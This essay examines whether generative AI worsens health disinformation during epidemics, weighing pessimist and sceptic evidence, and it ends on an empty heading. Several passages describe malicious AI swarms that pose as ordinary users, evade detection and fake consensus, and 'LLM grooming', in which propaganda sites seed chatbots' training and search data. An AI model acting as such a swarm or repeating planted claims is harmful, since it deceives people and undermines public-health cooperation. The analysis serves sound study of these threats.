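# AI, political manipulation and disinformation in health crises

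## How a health crisis depends on cooperation, and where AI could interfere

Public authorities can rarely stop an epidemic just by treating the sick. They also ask people to get vaccinated, stay at home while infectious, accept tests and let trained teams bury their relatives. These measures work only if enough people take part. Rumours and false claims have long accompanied epidemics, and governments and political groups sometimes spread them on purpose. These groups now have generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Researchers and health officials disagree about how this will affect epidemic control. Some expect the new tools to break the cooperation it depends on. Others think the tools matter little compared with older causes of distrust, or that they could help health authorities as much as their opponents.

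### Why one person's choice affects everyone else

Measles is the clearest example of a disease whose control depends on cooperation. When enough people in a community are immune, the virus has no route to those who are not, a condition called herd immunity. This protects people whose immune systems are too weak for the vaccine and babies too young for a first dose, as well as people who refuse it. The Oxford ethicist Giubilini (2020), in *Vaccination ethics*, classes herd immunity as a public good, like clean air, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit does not reduce another's.

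Community protection from vaccination is a public good, so people can free-ride on it. One parent's refusal to vaccinate a child almost never ends a town's protection, so the refusal looks harmless and the family still benefits. But protection fails when enough parents refuse, and for measles, where it requires about 95% immunity, a small minority is enough. A country can also have high coverage overall but a large gap in one school or congregation, which is why health agencies ask for high coverage in every community.

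In November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. A review commission had found that the same strain had circulated continuously for at least 12 months in each country (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026). In the United States, the virus spread "largely among the unvaccinated" (PBS News, *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status*, 2026). A year earlier, PAHO had reported that measles affected children under one more than any other group in the Americas. Infants depend heavily on the immunity of the people around them.

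None of this shows why people were unvaccinated. Many people in poorer countries cannot get the vaccine. For richer countries, Giubilini lists fear of side effects, religious objections, a preference for "natural" living and a general hesitancy that leads parents to delay. False claims contribute to only some of these motives, so falling vaccination rates alone are not a measure of disinformation.

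Ebola raises the same problem more painfully. A family that turns away the burial team or nurses a patient in secret may expose everyone who comes to the house. The virus spreads through contact with the body fluids of a sick or dead person, and in much of West Africa relatives wash and dress the dead before burial. *Misconceptions and Rumors about Ebola Virus Disease in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of earlier research, describes the funeral of a well-known midwife's assistant in Guinea, where mourners did not know the cause of death. Investigators linked the funeral to 85 confirmed cases. For *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* (2017), Tiffany, Dalziel and colleagues interviewed relatives and neighbours about 45 unsafe burials in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea, and estimated an average of 2.58 further cases per burial. The funerals themselves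 may have caused fewer, because nearly half of the people who touched the bodies had also cared for the patients and may have caught the virus then.

*Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* describes why families in Sierra Leone turned burial teams away in September 2014. Many of the people whom investigators interviewed denied that Ebola was real. They also objected that the teams were putting relatives in unmarked graves, often several bodies to a grave. That complaint was true, and correcting the false belief about Ebola would not have resolved it. People more readily accepted burials within the community, where families could take part and see what was happening.

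Officials can compel people only to a limited extent in a health crisis, since they cannot watch every household. *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* concludes that a government protects its citizens best by persuading them to take voluntary measures. Neema Rusibamayila Kimambo, WHO's representative in Kenya, made a similar point in October 2026, days after Kenya reported its first imported Ebola case. Kimambo said that information affects whether people who have met a patient come forward, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC urge coordinated action against misinformation undermining Ebola response* (2026).

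### False claims and the people who spread them

Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. A mourner who sincerely tells neighbours that Ebola does not exist is spreading misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread deliberately to deceive, as when a trader advertises a supplement as a substitute for the measles vaccine, knowing that it does nothing against the disease. Some sources define the terms differently. *Disinformation and public health* (2024), a WHO question-and-answer page, uses "misinformation" only for honest mistakes, and lists money, ideology, religion and politics among the motives for disinformation. A claim can also change from one kind to the other, as when a customer believes the trader and recommends the supplement to a friend.

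An influence operation is an organised, concealed effort by a state or political group to shift opinion. The best-known health example is Operation Infektion, in which the KGB, the Soviet security service, spread the story during the 1980s that the United States had invented AIDS. EU DisinfoLab's *EUDL Disinformation Glossary* (2023) classes it among Soviet "active measures", a term for political warfare by propaganda, disinformation and pressure. The KGB did this without AI that could generate text, which is relevant to estimating how much AI adds to such operations.

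Generative AI became visible in health disinformation through invented doctors. *Why bad health information can seem so convincing*, an article that the vaccine alliance Gavi republished in August 2026, describes AI-generated "doctors" who gave dubious advice to millions of social media users. These accounts look and sound medical, but viewers have no reliable way to check who is behind them. A deepfake, by contrast, is generated or altered audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, such as a clip in which a country's health minister appears to withdraw the measles vaccine. It exploits the authority of that person rather than that of the medical profession, and the person can at least come forward and deny it.

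A health-conspiracy community is a lasting network of people and outlets who hold that health authorities secretly cause, invent or exploit disease. Its members may pass on forged material, but they also share interpretations, grievances and friendships that last longer than any single claim. One example is the network of accounts and groups that took up "Plandemic", a 26-minute video from 2020. According to WHO's *Immunizing the public against misinformation*, the film falsely accused Anthony Fauci, then the leading infectious disease official in the United States, of manufacturing the coronavirus and sending it to China.

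### The word "infodemic"

Journalists and officials often call all of this an "infodemic". Rothkopf (2003) coined the word in *When the Buzz Bites Back*, a Washington Post article written during the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that began in southern China. Rothkopf meant a few facts mixed with fear, speculation and rumour, which modern communications spread so fast that the effects outgrow the event itself. While officials in Guangdong refused to acknowledge the outbreak, residents acting on rumours bought up white vinegar as a disinfectant, and a bottle that normally cost 50 cents sold for as much as $18. Rothkopf warned that infodemics would give demagogues new openings for manipulation, and recommended disclosing information fully and early rather than suppressing it.

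The word "infodemic" was then rarely used until 2020. Simon and Camargo (2024), in their encyclopaedia entry *Infodemic*, count 54 items containing it on Google Scholar up to the end of 2019, and more than 23,000 between 2019 and 2023. WHO popularised the term. It used it in a situation report on the new coronavirus in February 2020, and two weeks later its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told an audience of diplomats and security officials that "we're fighting an infodemic" as well as an epidemic, in a speech published as WHO's *Munich Security Conference* (2020). WHO's *Infodemic* now defines the term as too much information, including false or misleading information, during a disease outbreak, whether online or offline. Accurate information also counts, so a town could have an infodemic made up mostly of true but contradictory bulletins.

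WHO adds that an infodemic causes confusion and risky behaviour, breeds mistrust of health authorities and can lengthen outbreaks. These are causal claims, which need evidence as well as a definition. In *Are We Really Living in an 'Infodemic'?*, Camargo and Simon (2021) object to the metaphor. An epidemic has an identifiable pathogen, whereas rumours have many independent sources with different intentions. People also choose what to read, believe and pass on, unlike with a virus. Governments can also use the word to justify restrictions. Camargo and Simon note that 18 governments brought in decrees or emergency laws against the "infodemic" between January and July 2020, some with the potential to stifle the press. They accept that unreliable health information can have real consequences, but argue that using the metaphor takes for granted the spread and damage that are in dispute.

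### Five steps from a false claim to a worse epidemic

Anyone who holds that false content makes an epidemic worse is committed to a chain of five steps:

1. Someone makes the content.
2. The content reaches people.
3. It changes what those people believe, or whom they trust.
4. They act differently.
5. The epidemic changes.

The forged clip of the health minister may have almost no viewers. It may have a hundred thousand viewers but change nobody's mind, because nearly all of them decided against the vaccine years ago. It may alarm parents who still keep the appointment because the school requires the vaccine or a nurse they know reassures them. If a few dozen children do miss their doses, they may never be exposed to measles if they are scattered across a well-protected country, but an outbreak could spread among them if they all attend one village school.

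Each step also needs its own kind of evidence. Counts of AI-made videos are evidence of production, and view counts are evidence of reach. To learn whether beliefs changed, researchers have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not. Clinic records and burial reports are better evidence of behaviour than what people say they intend to do. The effect on the epidemic is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to estimate how the disease would have spread without the material. People arguing publicly about AI and health often infer an effect on the epidemic from production alone.

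AI can interfere most directly in the early part of the chain. It makes convincing articles, voices and faces easier to produce and to reproduce in other languages. It can help people get content seen by producing many versions for different audiences or by running accounts that pass for ordinary users. It may also change beliefs in ways a poster or broadcast cannot, because a chatbot can answer a doubter's particular objections. AI affects behaviour mostly through belief and trust, but a chatbot that gives the wrong clinic address or the wrong advice about a fever can change what someone does without changing their convictions.

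Political actors often target trust, the second half of the third step. A campaign need not convince anyone of a particular medical falsehood if it leaves them unwilling to listen to the ministry at all. Health Policy Watch's *How to Treat the Disinformation ‘Virus’ Undermining Health and Democracy* reports that Céline Jurgensen, France's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, told a World Health Assembly roundtable that many health disinformation narratives are "anti-system, anti-science" and try to create mistrust of public authorities in general. AI could add to this mistrust even when nobody believes the forgeries, because people who know that convincing fakes exist may begin to doubt genuine announcements. The damage might not show until the next outbreak, when fewer people cooperate with officials.

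### What it means to say that AI "amplifies" harm

AI amplifies health disinformation if the people who use it do more harm than they would without it. Suppose a political group could use hired writers to persuade 1,000 parents to skip a vaccination, or use AI to persuade 1,100. If it uses AI, the harm is 1,100 missed vaccinations, of which AI added 100. If AI-made posts replace human-made ones in the same readers' feeds and have the same effect, there is no amplification, however many posts there are. AI may still save the group money, but that affects the epidemic only if the group spends the savings on reaching or persuading more people.

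The comparison can also give the opposite result. Someone who has no staff or money and does not speak the local language might have done nothing without AI, so everything they achieve with it would count as amplification. Easier production does not mean that such newcomers will find an audience.

Amplification is also only one part of AI's total effect on a health crisis. Health ministries, doctors and patients use the same technology, and their use might offset some or all of the added harm. A person can therefore believe that AI makes propagandists more effective but leaves the public better protected overall.

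### Three positions

People who expect AI to make health disinformation much worse argue that it increases the production, reach and persuasiveness of disinformation all at once, and that this changes people's behaviour enough to damage the collective response. They accept all five steps but reject the assumption that the old limits on reach and persuasion, such as the cost of skilled writers and the difficulty of addressing each audience in its own terms, will continue to hold.

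A more sceptical group gives more weight to distrust, to people's demand for claims that suit what they already think, and to political leaders with large audiences of their own. Its members accept that AI makes false content cheap to produce, but they dispute that this leads many more people to see it or believe it. They argue that attention is limited, that false content was never scarce, and that most people who seek it out already distrusted the authorities. On this view, a health ministry that wants to protect vaccination should look first at its own conduct and at what politicians say.

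The most hopeful position is that AI can strengthen the public response. Its supporters accept that AI can change beliefs, and may accept that the effect is large, but they argue that the change can be for the better. A system that can persuade a worried parent to refuse a vaccine can also help the parent decide to accept it, by answering questions patiently at any hour and in the parent's own language.

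## The case that AI will make health disinformation much worse

People who expect AI to make false health claims far more damaging argue that earlier campaigns were weak because they depended on human labour. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, tried to influence Americans on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), an article by 22 researchers that appeared in Science in January 2026, reports that one percent of users saw 70% of the company's content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. It attributes some of this to the cost and slow pace of human-run operations, and argues that AI can remove both limits. If that is right, the weak results of past campaigns are not a reliable guide to how well future ones will work.

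### Cheaper messages in more languages

The most obvious limit on health disinformation is the money needed to produce it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, write that malicious actors can now produce personalised health misinformation "at negligible cost". They have in mind both sellers of unproven remedies and states that see an advantage in weakening another country's health.

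Suppose one message in 10,000 leads a parent to cancel a vaccination appointment. If each message costs a dollar to write and post, each cancellation costs the campaign $10,000. At a hundredth of a cent per message, it costs $1. The cheaper campaign might be worth running even though its messages are no more persuasive. But the calculation works only if the extra messages reach new people, and gaining followers still costs money even with AI.

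The ease of producing text with AI also makes it harder to check. Health agencies used to vet a small set of advisories before release. DeVerna and colleagues point out that no agency could vet the millions of versions that AI can write for different audiences and languages, so even well-meaning agencies could spread mistakes without noticing. Moderators and fact-checkers have a harder task, because they have to find the material before they can check it.

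Language barriers used to protect some communities from foreign disinformation. A foreign group that wanted to turn villagers against Ebola burial teams needed writers who knew the villagers' home language. A model can now supply passable text in many languages, and the posts may stay up longer if the platform has few moderators who can read them. The best-documented example involves more widely spoken languages. Iranian operators who wrote their prompts mostly in Persian used ChatGPT to polish English articles, which small news outlets then published. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. DeVerna and colleagues cite research in which AI's non-English answers to health questions were substantially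 less accurate, but this is less of a problem for propagandists, who need only fluent text, than for patients seeking advice.

AI also lets a campaign tailor its message to each person. A leaflet has to address every parent at once, but a model can write to one parent about fertility, another about ingredients and a third about a government they already dislike. A chatbot can also answer each objection as the parent raises it. Early experiments suggest that such conversations can shift attitudes, including towards vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The campaign still has to learn what each person fears. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents, programs that can act by themselves over long periods, to do this by mapping social networks and tracking what each community believes and discusses.

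### Borrowed and invented authority

A tailored message is more convincing if it seems to come from a doctor or an official. *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a series of accounts that used deepfakes of real doctors and academics to sell health products. One of the academics, Professor Taylor-Robinson, was falsely presented as a menopause expert. His university reported the posts to TikTok, which at first replied that it had found no violations. A real person can deny a deepfake, but in this case that did not get the posts removed promptly.

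The people running the accounts in that investigation wanted to make money, but political groups invent authorities too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The same method could be used to invent a medical association that endorses a false claim about a vaccine.

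### Crowds that one operator controls

Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about fake personas that work together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt in real time to replies and engagement, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

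Older networks of automated accounts tended to post the same text on a schedule, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm of AI agents might avoid this kind of detection. An operator who wanted to disrupt measles vaccination in one city could have agents join its parenting groups months in advance and chat about sleep and school places in local slang. When a clinic announced a vaccination day, some agents could post differently worded worries while others liked the posts. They could drop themes that attracted no interest and return to those that drew anxious replies. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms may run millions of small tests of this kind, far faster than human campaigners could.

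The aim would be what they call "synthetic consensus", in which one operator's view looks like the view of a whole community. This could mislead even a careful reader. A parent might think that a report of a child falling ill after the vaccine is twice as likely to appear if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe. Ten independent reports should then double the parent's odds that it is dangerous ten times, raising them about a thousandfold. If one operator wrote all ten, and would have done so whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, the reports should not change the odds at all, but the parent cannot tell which is the case.

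Schroeder and colleagues doubt that health authorities could cancel the threat by using swarms of their own. Social media often rewards outrage and fear, and public agencies are not free to impersonate people or exploit their emotions. The researchers also expect swarms to harass academics, journalists and politicians until some withdraw from public life. If local doctors also withdrew during an outbreak, their patients would lose the people best placed to correct a rumour.

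Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize" and mention trends that could reduce them, including public scepticism of unverified content and a move towards smaller online communities. They cite deepfakes from the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but these are not examples of swarms, and the paper describes no swarm that has disrupted a health campaign.

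### Harm that leaves no record

DeVerna and colleagues worry that AI could already be causing harm that nobody sees. They begin with a 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had consulted ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain. They could not retrieve the conversation, and wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what the chatbot had told him.

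Other health guidance usually leaves a record. Clinicians write notes, doctors report drugs' side effects, and regulators can look up misleading advertisements. But only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see a chatbot's advice, and the user may not realise it was wrong, because false answers read as smoothly as true ones. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may never connect the conversation with a late diagnosis. DeVerna and colleagues argue that doctors, researchers and regulators therefore cannot detect or correct a pattern of harm.

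They distinguish people who seek out AI's advice from people who come across it by chance. Those who seek it out at least know that they are consulting an AI. About a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026. In a survey of US adults early that year, 65% of those who used it for health advice said that getting quick answers was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately.

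People who come across AI content by chance may not know that AI made it. They may scroll past an AI-generated doctor, or read a reply about vaccine safety that Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, wrote for somebody else. Researchers also find this exposure hard to measure, because social media companies have withdrawn much of the data access they once offered.

Anyone can post false claims on social media, but to mislead people who ask a chatbot, a propagandist has to change the chatbot's answer.

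### Propaganda written for chatbots

Propagandists can try to influence chatbots by filling the web with pages for AI companies to collect as training data. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about building a multilingual language model, reports that the network, usually called Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles that year. Schroeder and colleagues note that the network copies articles across hundreds of domains, and that its sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that its main audience is the software that gathers training text for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming". The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data.

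Such pages can affect a chatbot in two ways. During training, a model may absorb a claim that appears on many pages and keep it until the developer trains the model again. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a false page can affect an answer just by appearing in the results. The second way is more worrying in an outbreak, since a rumour that began this week could appear in an answer today.

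NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots with claims it has already found to be false. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated them 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to companies giving chatbots web access and making them decline fewer questions, changes that also improved some answers. In January 2026 the rate was still above 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Chatbots did worse in Russian and Chinese, with failure rates above 50% in *AI Misinformation Monitor* by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), although those rates count refusals to answer as failures.

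A test in July 2026 was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had recently spread. Each chatbot got two questions per story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often still. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions, and the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. The stories NPR describes are also about subjects such as the war in Ukraine, not disease.

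The July result weakens the pessimists' case, because people who switched from a search engine to one of these chatbots would, on average, have been misled less often.

They can reply that a new outbreak is a harder test. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. In the first days of an epidemic, dozens of pages might repeat a local rumour before anyone has refuted it. Publishing a correction may not help immediately. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online, and got misinformation from them both before and after it had written about the claims. Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, which could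 take longer than the outbreak lasts.

### What investigators have found in use

By October 2026, AI-made falsehoods accounted for nearly a quarter of everything that the charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). That figure reflects the claims Full Fact chose to examine, not what the public sees.

For Full Fact's larger study, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity and the University of Westminster collected 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. People in the UK had seen them tens of millions of times in total. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantially false or misleading impression. Using a model for assessing the risk of harm, they found that 46 of the 112 had real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, while the other 66 had very little or none. Harm to individual and public health was one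 of eight kinds of damage they identified. The others included unrest, financial scams and belief in conspiracy theories.

The study partly supports the pessimists. Some AI fakes are plainly dangerous and widely seen, but most of the items in the collection looked close to harmless. The researchers say their collection is not an exhaustive sample. They assessed the items' potential effects but did not measure what viewers went on to believe or do.

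Evidence about political groups comes largely from AI companies, which can see how customers use their products. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Neither campaign was about health, but both relied on invented authority.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They recruited local researchers, who wrote much of what the centre published and apparently didn't know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and how some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But AI fakes were a minority of the work.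 According to NPR, the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

In one of those reports, the operators described posing as a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly to news of it. A forged instruction from a health ministry could make a school cancel a vaccination day in the same way. But the deception in Peru relied on impersonating an authority, which people could do long before AI. OpenAI also found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

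The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that placing false stories in established outlets had reached more people than fake social media accounts had. It also said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the work easier.

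Earlier reports had found even less success. In its first report on such campaigns, in May 2024, OpenAI said that they had produced more content with fewer errors but had not reached large audiences (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI later gave its lowest impact rating to a campaign that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT user data, because most of the posts drew little or no response. These reports cover only the campaigns that OpenAI caught, and a more skilled group might run a model on its own computers, where no company can monitor its use.

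### From exposure to illness

The pessimists have good evidence about the first step, producing content. On the second step, spread, they can show that some material travels far, especially when an established outlet or a popular video carries it. But mass-produced comments, which should benefit most from low costs, have spread poorly. For the third step, persuasion, they rely on experiments.

The evidence that AI disinformation would change behaviour and worsen disease comes mainly from the effects of human-made content. DeVerna and colleagues cite studies in which anti-vaccine material reduced vaccination and added to the burden of disease during COVID-19. They reason that AI lets people produce more of this material and target it more precisely. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI-made posts would add to the false claims people already see rather than just replace human-made ones.

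Pessimists can answer that direct evidence is missing because nobody can collect it, and DeVerna and colleagues give good reasons to believe this about private conversations with chatbots. But the lack of records would also hide cases in which a chatbot talked somebody out of a false belief. Falling vaccination in a particular district would still appear in clinic records, even if doctors could not tell whether AI contributed to it.

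## The case that distrust, demand and political leaders matter more than AI

People who doubt that AI will make health disinformation much worse agree that it has made false claims easier to produce. Those who study misinformation argue that false claims were already plentiful and that most people see few of them. Those who work on epidemics argue that people turn away vaccinators and burial teams because of what governments, health agencies and political leaders have done. The two arguments fit together because, if distrust creates the demand for false claims, people who distrust the authorities already had plenty of them, and people who trust the authorities mostly ignore them.

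### Why a larger supply may add little

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) reason that more misinformation raises consumption only if people previously wanted false stories they could not find, or if the stories were too expensive to produce or access. They see no sign of either. A false story costs little to invent and, unlike much good journalism, is rarely behind a paywall. A parent who suspects the measles vaccine can already find dozens of articles against it in a minute, and one more, written by AI, would mostly take time from the others. The new article also doesn't need to be especially good, because readers who want such a story care more about the narrative it supports than about its details.

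In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper about elections, Simon and Altay (2025) break the argument that AI will worsen misinformation into premises. AI must help producers of misinformation more than producers of reliable information, and the content must reach people, hold their attention and persuade them. Even if only producers of misinformation used AI, Simon and Altay think most of the content would fail for lack of an audience, because people would not have more time to read it. Most people also get their news from a few familiar outlets, where posts from unknown accounts never appear.

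*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) draws on studies that tracked what people saw online. It reports that untrustworthy websites made up between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic, on average, in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Large totals can hide a small share of what people see. Posts by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the 2016 US election influence campaign, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

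Budak and colleagues think people's own choices matter more than platforms steering them towards extreme material, although low exposure alone does not prove this. When Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline in 2021, its users moved to similar sites, so their consumption of fringe content did not fall noticeably. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, users with chronological feeds saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with algorithmically ranked feeds. Simon and Altay add that people with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites.

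Other researchers interpret the evidence differently. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" among academics and cites a Nature commentary arguing that online misinformation threatens democracy more than people think. The tracking studies are limited too, because most rate whole websites rather than individual articles and often miss what people see in phone apps. The vaccine figure also predates COVID-19 and ChatGPT.

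### Better fakes and tailored messages

AI could also make false content more convincing. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that reliable sources can use the same tools and start with a far larger audience. If 99 of every 100 news items people see are reliable, doubling the appeal of misleading items would add one more of them, while making reliable items just 1% more appealing would add about one more of those. By their calculation, misleading content would need a boost about 100 times as large as reliable content's to tip the balance, or about 20 times if it made up 5% of the total. They know of no argument for so large an imbalance. But the calculation treats one reliable item as cancelling one misleading item, and a frightening story about a child's seizure may influence a parent more than a reassuring bulletin does.

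The 2024 elections offered a test of whether better fakes matter. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined all 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide that the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some candidates had used AI openly to translate a speech, and one with laryngitis had cloned his own voice. Four more cases were financial scams rather than political messages.

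Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. Much of the year's misinformation used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down footage, misleading cuts and old photographs with new captions. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of false claims about the US election. In India, someone made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not" from a clip.

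This is good evidence that the deceptive deepfakes of 2024 gave propagandists little they could not already buy. It is weaker evidence about the dangers that pessimists now emphasise. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one clip but not for each of a thousand versions in thirty languages, and a video editor cannot hold a conversation with every worried parent. The database also includes only cases that journalists noticed, so it would probably miss a network of convincing fake users. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be incomplete, and that their argument about demand may fit best in polarised countries with close races, where the parties have already supplied voters with all the claims they want.

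*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for why so few AI fakes deceived anyone. Influencers and political consultants tended to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because deception risked legal trouble and damage to their reputations. This explanation is less reassuring, since an anonymous group abroad spreading rumours about a vaccine has no reputation to protect.

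AI cuts the cost of writing a separate message for each parent, but someone must still pay to deliver it. Karthik Tadepalli's blog post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) describes campaigns in the US midterm elections that had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

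### When a small audience is enough

Most of this research is about elections, where a campaign that persuades 1% of voters rarely changes who governs. The sceptics' case is weaker for epidemics. Measles can spread if little more than 5% of a community lacks immunity, so a shift of one or two percentage points can matter where vaccination coverage is close to the threshold. The 1% of Americans who consumed most of the vaccine-sceptical content amount to more than three million people, enough to sustain outbreaks wherever many of them live close together.

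The sceptics can answer that these people had mostly made up their minds already. To add harm, AI would have to reach hesitant parents who do not look for such material, and the tracking studies suggest that these parents see little of it.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose a disinformation campaign cut vaccination from 95% to 94%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 8,000 children who had been exposed to the campaign and 8,000 who had not. Simon and Altay describe an eight-month American experiment on political advertising that involved 2 million voters and found only small effects on turnout. A study of a few hundred people that finds no effect on vaccination therefore gives little evidence about whether a one-point fall occurred. But an effect too small for ordinary studies to find is also hardly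 evidence that AI will make epidemics much worse.

The sceptics' evidence is also thinnest where Ebola spreads. Simon, Altay and Mercier say they rely mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive news media and cannot rule out larger harm elsewhere. Budak and colleagues expect people outside the United States and Western Europe to see more false and extreme content. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading material went to content from outside the United States.

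### Distrust with a history

In May 2026 an angry crowd burned down an Ebola treatment tent in Mongbwalu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. International responders reacted by doing more to educate people and correct false rumours. Sriram Shamasunder, in *Ebola Outbreak – a Crisis of History, Not Misinformation* (2026), argues that they had misread the problem. The rumours that Ebola was a hoax, or that responders were spreading it, were plainly false, but they seemed plausible because people there had experienced real exploitation, insecurity and neglect.

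People in the region have lived through decades of violence and displacement, and have seen outsiders profit from their minerals. Few of those outsiders helped when children fell ill with malaria or diarrhoea. Large teams then arrived for a single disease, Ebola, that also worried foreign governments. Residents who conclude that the teams are not there for their benefit are reasoning from experience, and a leaflet about how Ebola spreads does not address their reasons. Shamasunder adds that many of the governments now asking for trust spent the previous year withdrawing aid that had paid for basic care.

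Shamasunder also draws on the Ebola epidemic in Guinea a decade earlier, where families hid the sick and buried the dead at night. The responders persuaded opposition politicians to support the government's measures, sent anthropologists to listen to communities and redesigned burials with local people. Enough communities then cooperated, including some people who may still have doubted that Ebola was real. This is an important objection to fighting rumours with facts alone, because people can cooperate with officials they have come to trust without believing everything those officials say.

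However, the essay is an account by people who took part, and they changed several things at once while the epidemic was running its course. Stronger evidence that official conduct can damage health comes from two studies of real abuses. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018) compared people before and after the press exposed the study, accounting for how far they lived from Tuskegee. They estimated that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half, because men who had lost trust in doctors used less medical care.

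The other abuse took place in Pakistan, where the CIA used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. After this became public in July 2011, the Taliban used it in propaganda against vaccinators. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) found that childhood vaccination then fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support. The episode supports Shamasunder's view that real conduct gives rumours their force. But it fits poorly with the claim that propaganda hardly matters, because the Taliban's campaign may have turned a scandal about one operation into a reason to refuse every vaccine.

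### Leaders and officials as sources

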